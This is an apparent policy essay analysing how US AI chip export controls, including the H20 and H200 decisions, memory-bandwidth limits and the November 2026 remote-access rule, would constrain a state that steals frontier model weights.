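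Weights have more in common with a stock of fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium ready for use in a bomb. A state that seized enough of it would skip the part of the job that Wellerstein considers the largest, and the Livermore experiment suggests that a few good physicists could handle much of the design. For a weapons laboratory or a hacking unit, stolen weights would work in much the same way, since the expensive step is over and the remaining one is small. The resemblance ends there, because a bomb uses up the material while a model can answer questions indefinitely. (The 100 tons that the Soviet physicists found in Germany were raw uranium oxide, and they resemble the foreign memory stacks that Huawei stockpiled before the controls. Both bought time until the owner could produce its own.)

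The closest comparison to stolen weights is a captured weapon with little ammunition. Its new owner can use it immediately without understanding how it was built, but how much he can use it depends on the ammunition he can make or buy. China's copies of a Russian fighter were similarly limited in how much they could fly. According to Gilli and Gilli, the Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the original.

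Ammunition is usually easier to make than the weapon that fires it, but AI chips are much harder to produce than a copy of stolen model weights. Chips also last for years, while ammunition is used up, so a chip shortage limits how many tasks a state can run at once but doesn't eventually leave the model unusable.

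## How chip controls would be drawn if theft is expected

US officials wrote most of the chip rules to stop China from training frontier models, so the limits are mostly based on the chip specifications that matter for training. Officials who expected China to steal a finished model would care more about the chips needed to run it. A chip can be poor at training models but good at running them, and Nvidia legally sold China such a chip throughout 2024.

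### What the thresholds measure

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it crossed both of two limits, a TPP of 4,800 and a link speed of 600 gigabytes per second. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), officials expected this to leave Chinese buyers with the V100, a chip from 2017. They assumed Nvidia would need years to develop a replacement that stayed under one of the limits.

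Nvidia needed very little time to adapt to the limit. Its chips contain fuses that the company can blow after manufacture, normally to switch off a defective part. Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s to slow the links between chips. The H800 took only minor redesign. Officials knew by December 2022 that the limit had failed but did not change it until October 2023. In the meantime, almost nobody bothered to smuggle the original chips.

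The 2023 rule dropped link speed as a criterion and added a second way for a chip to be controlled. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), a chip is controlled if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without the density test, a designer could avoid the controls by splitting one strong chip into several small ones and selling them as a set. A milder tier, which requires notice to the Bureau of Industry and Security, starts at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

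Nvidia designed the H20 to pass just under all of these lines.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,370 | 2.9 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 141 | 4.8 |

Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 thresholds limited a chip's memory.

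### The H20

The H20's slow arithmetic severely limits its use for training. Pre-training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.66 million GPU-hours on H800s. With H20s, it would have taken 6.7 times as many, or about 17.8 million, so DeepSeek's 2,048-chip cluster would have needed about a year instead of eight weeks.

Writing answers for a single user depends on memory bandwidth instead. With V3's 37 gigabytes of active weights, the H20 reaches

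4,000 ÷ 37 ≈ 108 tokens per second,

against 90 for the H100. The advantage disappears in large batches. DeepSeek's writing machines got 1,850 tokens per second out of each H800, which took about 7% of the chip's 8-bit arithmetic. The same output would take nearly half of an H20's, so the H20 would probably fall short. It does best when it gives quick replies to a few users at a time, which suits a hacking team better than a public chatbot.

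Heim and Lin said in a February 2025 RAND commentary that H20 sales would let China get round the controls on high-bandwidth memory. A Chinese company that could no longer buy the memory on its own could still buy it attached to an H20. That April the government imposed a new licence requirement, which Nvidia told investors covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

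In July, the US government reversed its decision to restrict H20 sales to China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, tied the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets and called the H20 only Nvidia's fourth-best chip. He wanted Chinese developers to keep building on American technology. Nvidia said a ban would drive its Chinese customers to Huawei.

Later events have weakened the argument about dependence. Beijing discouraged companies from buying the H20 within weeks, and Nvidia sold few. Tang and Tran describe the same pattern with the H200. Beijing reportedly tied some import approvals to purchases of Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, and Tang and Tran saw no sign that American sales were changing China's push for its own chips.

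Lutnick's description of the H20 as a minor chip is fair for a country that has to train its own models but wrong for one that has stolen a model's weights. Running a stolen model does not require the arithmetic speed that the H20 lacks.

### Limits on memory

Heim told ChinaTalk that banning high-bandwidth memory (HBM) "likely has a greater impact on deployment than training". Generating answers depends on memory bandwidth much more than training does. Heim did not think the official documents stated limiting deployment as a motive, although the Bureau mentioned inference at scale when it justified the controls.

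Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes that the December 2024 rule also extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made goods. That mattered because two of the three main HBM makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean.

The memory controls cut the number of chips Huawei can build, which hurts training as well as inference. They have also led Huawei to put slower memory into half of its 2026 output, and those chips are good for reading text but poor for generating it. So the controls do little against a thief who wants a model to read a population's messages, but much more against one who wants thousands of agents to reason at length.

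### Capping each chip or capping the total

A cap on the quality of each chip does not stop a buyer from buying more chips. Extra chips compensate poorly for low quality in training, where tens of thousands of chips constantly exchange results, but they work well for running a finished model, because separate copies have nothing to exchange. A state can run one copy of the stolen weights on each small group of weak chips and add groups until it has enough. A fixed quality cap also puts Chinese training further behind each year as American chips improve, but it does not slow down a stolen model that is already running.

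The January 2026 policy on the H200 caps both the quality and the quantity of chips. In the Federal Register (2026), the Bureau set the quality limits at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which the H200 and AMD's MI325X both meet. The quantity limit for each product is half of what its maker has shipped to American customers, so AMD's chip has its own allowance. If this limit allowed a million H200s, as outside estimates suggest, China would gain as much memory bandwidth as 1.4 million H100s provide.

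The remote-access rule of November 2026 limits only quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security explains that it wants to keep foreign data centres from supplying enough computing power for the "training or running" of advanced models. The threshold is 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. That is low for training a frontier model, but those chips could run between 760 and 7,600 copies of a stolen model on long tasks.

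Setting the cap in TPP makes this worse. The same 12 million TPP would allow 5,070 chips with the H20's specifications, which together would have eight times the memory bandwidth of the H100s. A cap meant to limit weight thieves would also count memory bandwidth.

A low threshold encourages users to split their work. Members of Tang and Tran's working group thought that if a sensitive job could run on ten separate clusters, regulators would have to set the threshold a tenth as high. Running a stolen model is easier to split up than training one. V3 fits on ten H100s, so a thief could spread 760 H100s over 76 rentals of ten chips each. A threshold low enough to catch each rental would also catch universities and start-ups.

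Small allowances have the same problem. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, Burga criticised an exception in the AI Diffusion Rule that let a company in a middle-tier country import up to 1,700 H100s a year, worth $42.5 million, without a licence. A smuggler can set up a shell company for a few thousand dollars and use the exception. Burga proposed cutting the limit to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, which would make large-scale smuggling much harder. But one shell company's 200 chips could still be enough for a small hacking programme.

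Quantity caps are therefore the controls that limit a thief, but only one who wants to run the stolen model at large scale. No plausible cap is tight enough to prevent small-scale use.

### Old stock and late rules

Heim said that the controls do not immediately stop anyone from training an advanced model, because they work on the long-term supply of chips. A theft takes effect as soon as the thief has the model running. If the United States cut a state off from all foreign chips in January 2027, and that state stole a model the same month, it would still have every chip it had already bought or made.

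Some of that old stock is more useful to a thief than its rating suggests. Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, according to CSIS. They add only about 150,000 H100-equivalents by TPP to a national stock of roughly two million, but they equal 1.2 million H100s by memory bandwidth. Government officials also told CSIS that Huawei had used shell companies to get more than two million processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That is enough for a million Ascend 910Cs, though about a quarter fail when Huawei joins the processors to their memory.

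Slow rule-making gives Chinese buyers time to add to their stock. News of the plan to restrict HBM was out by August 2024, but the rule did not appear until December, and Chinese buyers stockpiled in the meantime. CSIS argues that the delay gave up the advantage of surprise.

The Bureau moved faster in November 2026, when its rule took effect three days after its release. The rule also covers some chips already installed in foreign data centres, which can need a new authorisation if their use changes, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The rule does not reach chips inside China.

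Burga describes chips that need a renewable licence to keep working at full speed. A government could in principle respond to a theft as quickly as it happens by letting the licence lapse. Chips already in China have no such feature. Nvidia's software can report which country some of its newest chips are in, but the company stresses that the software cannot switch them off. Burga opposes selling even licence-locked chips to China, because a state might defeat the lock.

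### Whether controls encourage theft

Critics can argue that chip controls increase the incentive for the theft they are supposed to withstand. If China could buy all the chips it wanted, it could train its own models, and stealing one would save it less. Aschenbrenner guesses that the controls triple that saving.

In February 2023 ASML accused a former employee in China of taking proprietary data, which CSIS describes as an attempt to get around export controls. Later that year Chinese intelligence read the US commerce secretary's emails, apparently to learn about the controls. Neither case involved an AI model, and the second was spying on the policy rather than stealing technology to get around it.

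Chinese companies and spies also stole a great deal before the first AI chip controls in October 2022. Several years earlier, the American chipmaker Micron accused the Chinese company Fujian Jinhua of stealing its memory designs, and hackers were taking stealth aircraft designs in 2007. Prosecutors say that Linwei Ding began copying Google's files in May 2022. Lohn attributes the new interest in stealing models to what they can do in cyber operations. A chip shortage can strengthen that motive, but China would have it anyway.

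Chip controls make training more expensive, which makes stealing a model more attractive, but they also leave fewer chips to run it, which makes it less valuable for large-scale use. The critics' argument also omits this second effect. Which effect is stronger depends on the rule. A rule that blocks training chips but allows inference chips, as the H20 policy did, gives a state both a stronger reason to steal a model and the means to use it. Limits on memory bandwidth make theft less rewarding, at least for a state that wants to use the model widely.

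### What the money buys

In 2025 the Bureau had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million to police all American exports with both civil and military uses. The Information, a technology news site, had found evidence that eight smuggling networks each had deals worth more than $100 million, which together would total at least four times the Bureau's annual budget.

Public estimates of what it would cost to secure a frontier lab are scarce. RAND's security levels give dollar figures only for the attacker's budget. Aschenbrenner's 10% slowdown gives a very rough idea. A tenth of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 would be $5 billion, or 25 times the Bureau's budget, for a single company. Most of that would be lost time rather than spending, and Heim thought that some useful measures would not reduce efficiency.

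CSIS wants more spending on the Bureau's staff, enforcement agents and data analysis, and wants the intelligence agencies to help as they did in the Cold War. It argues that the advantage in AI is moving from company secrets, such as weights, towards data centres, which are easier to protect. It also thinks the controls cost American industry less than Nvidia's lost sales to China. Nvidia could not meet demand after 2022, so chips that did not go to China went to other customers, mostly American.

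Spending on export enforcement remains useful after a theft, but it has little effect on a thief with a few hundred chips. Of the two, only lab security helps against dangerous uses that need few chips, and a single failure gives the thief that model permanently. Another $100 million would raise the Bureau of Industry and Security's budget by half, but it is only 0.2% of OpenAI's yearly spending on compute.
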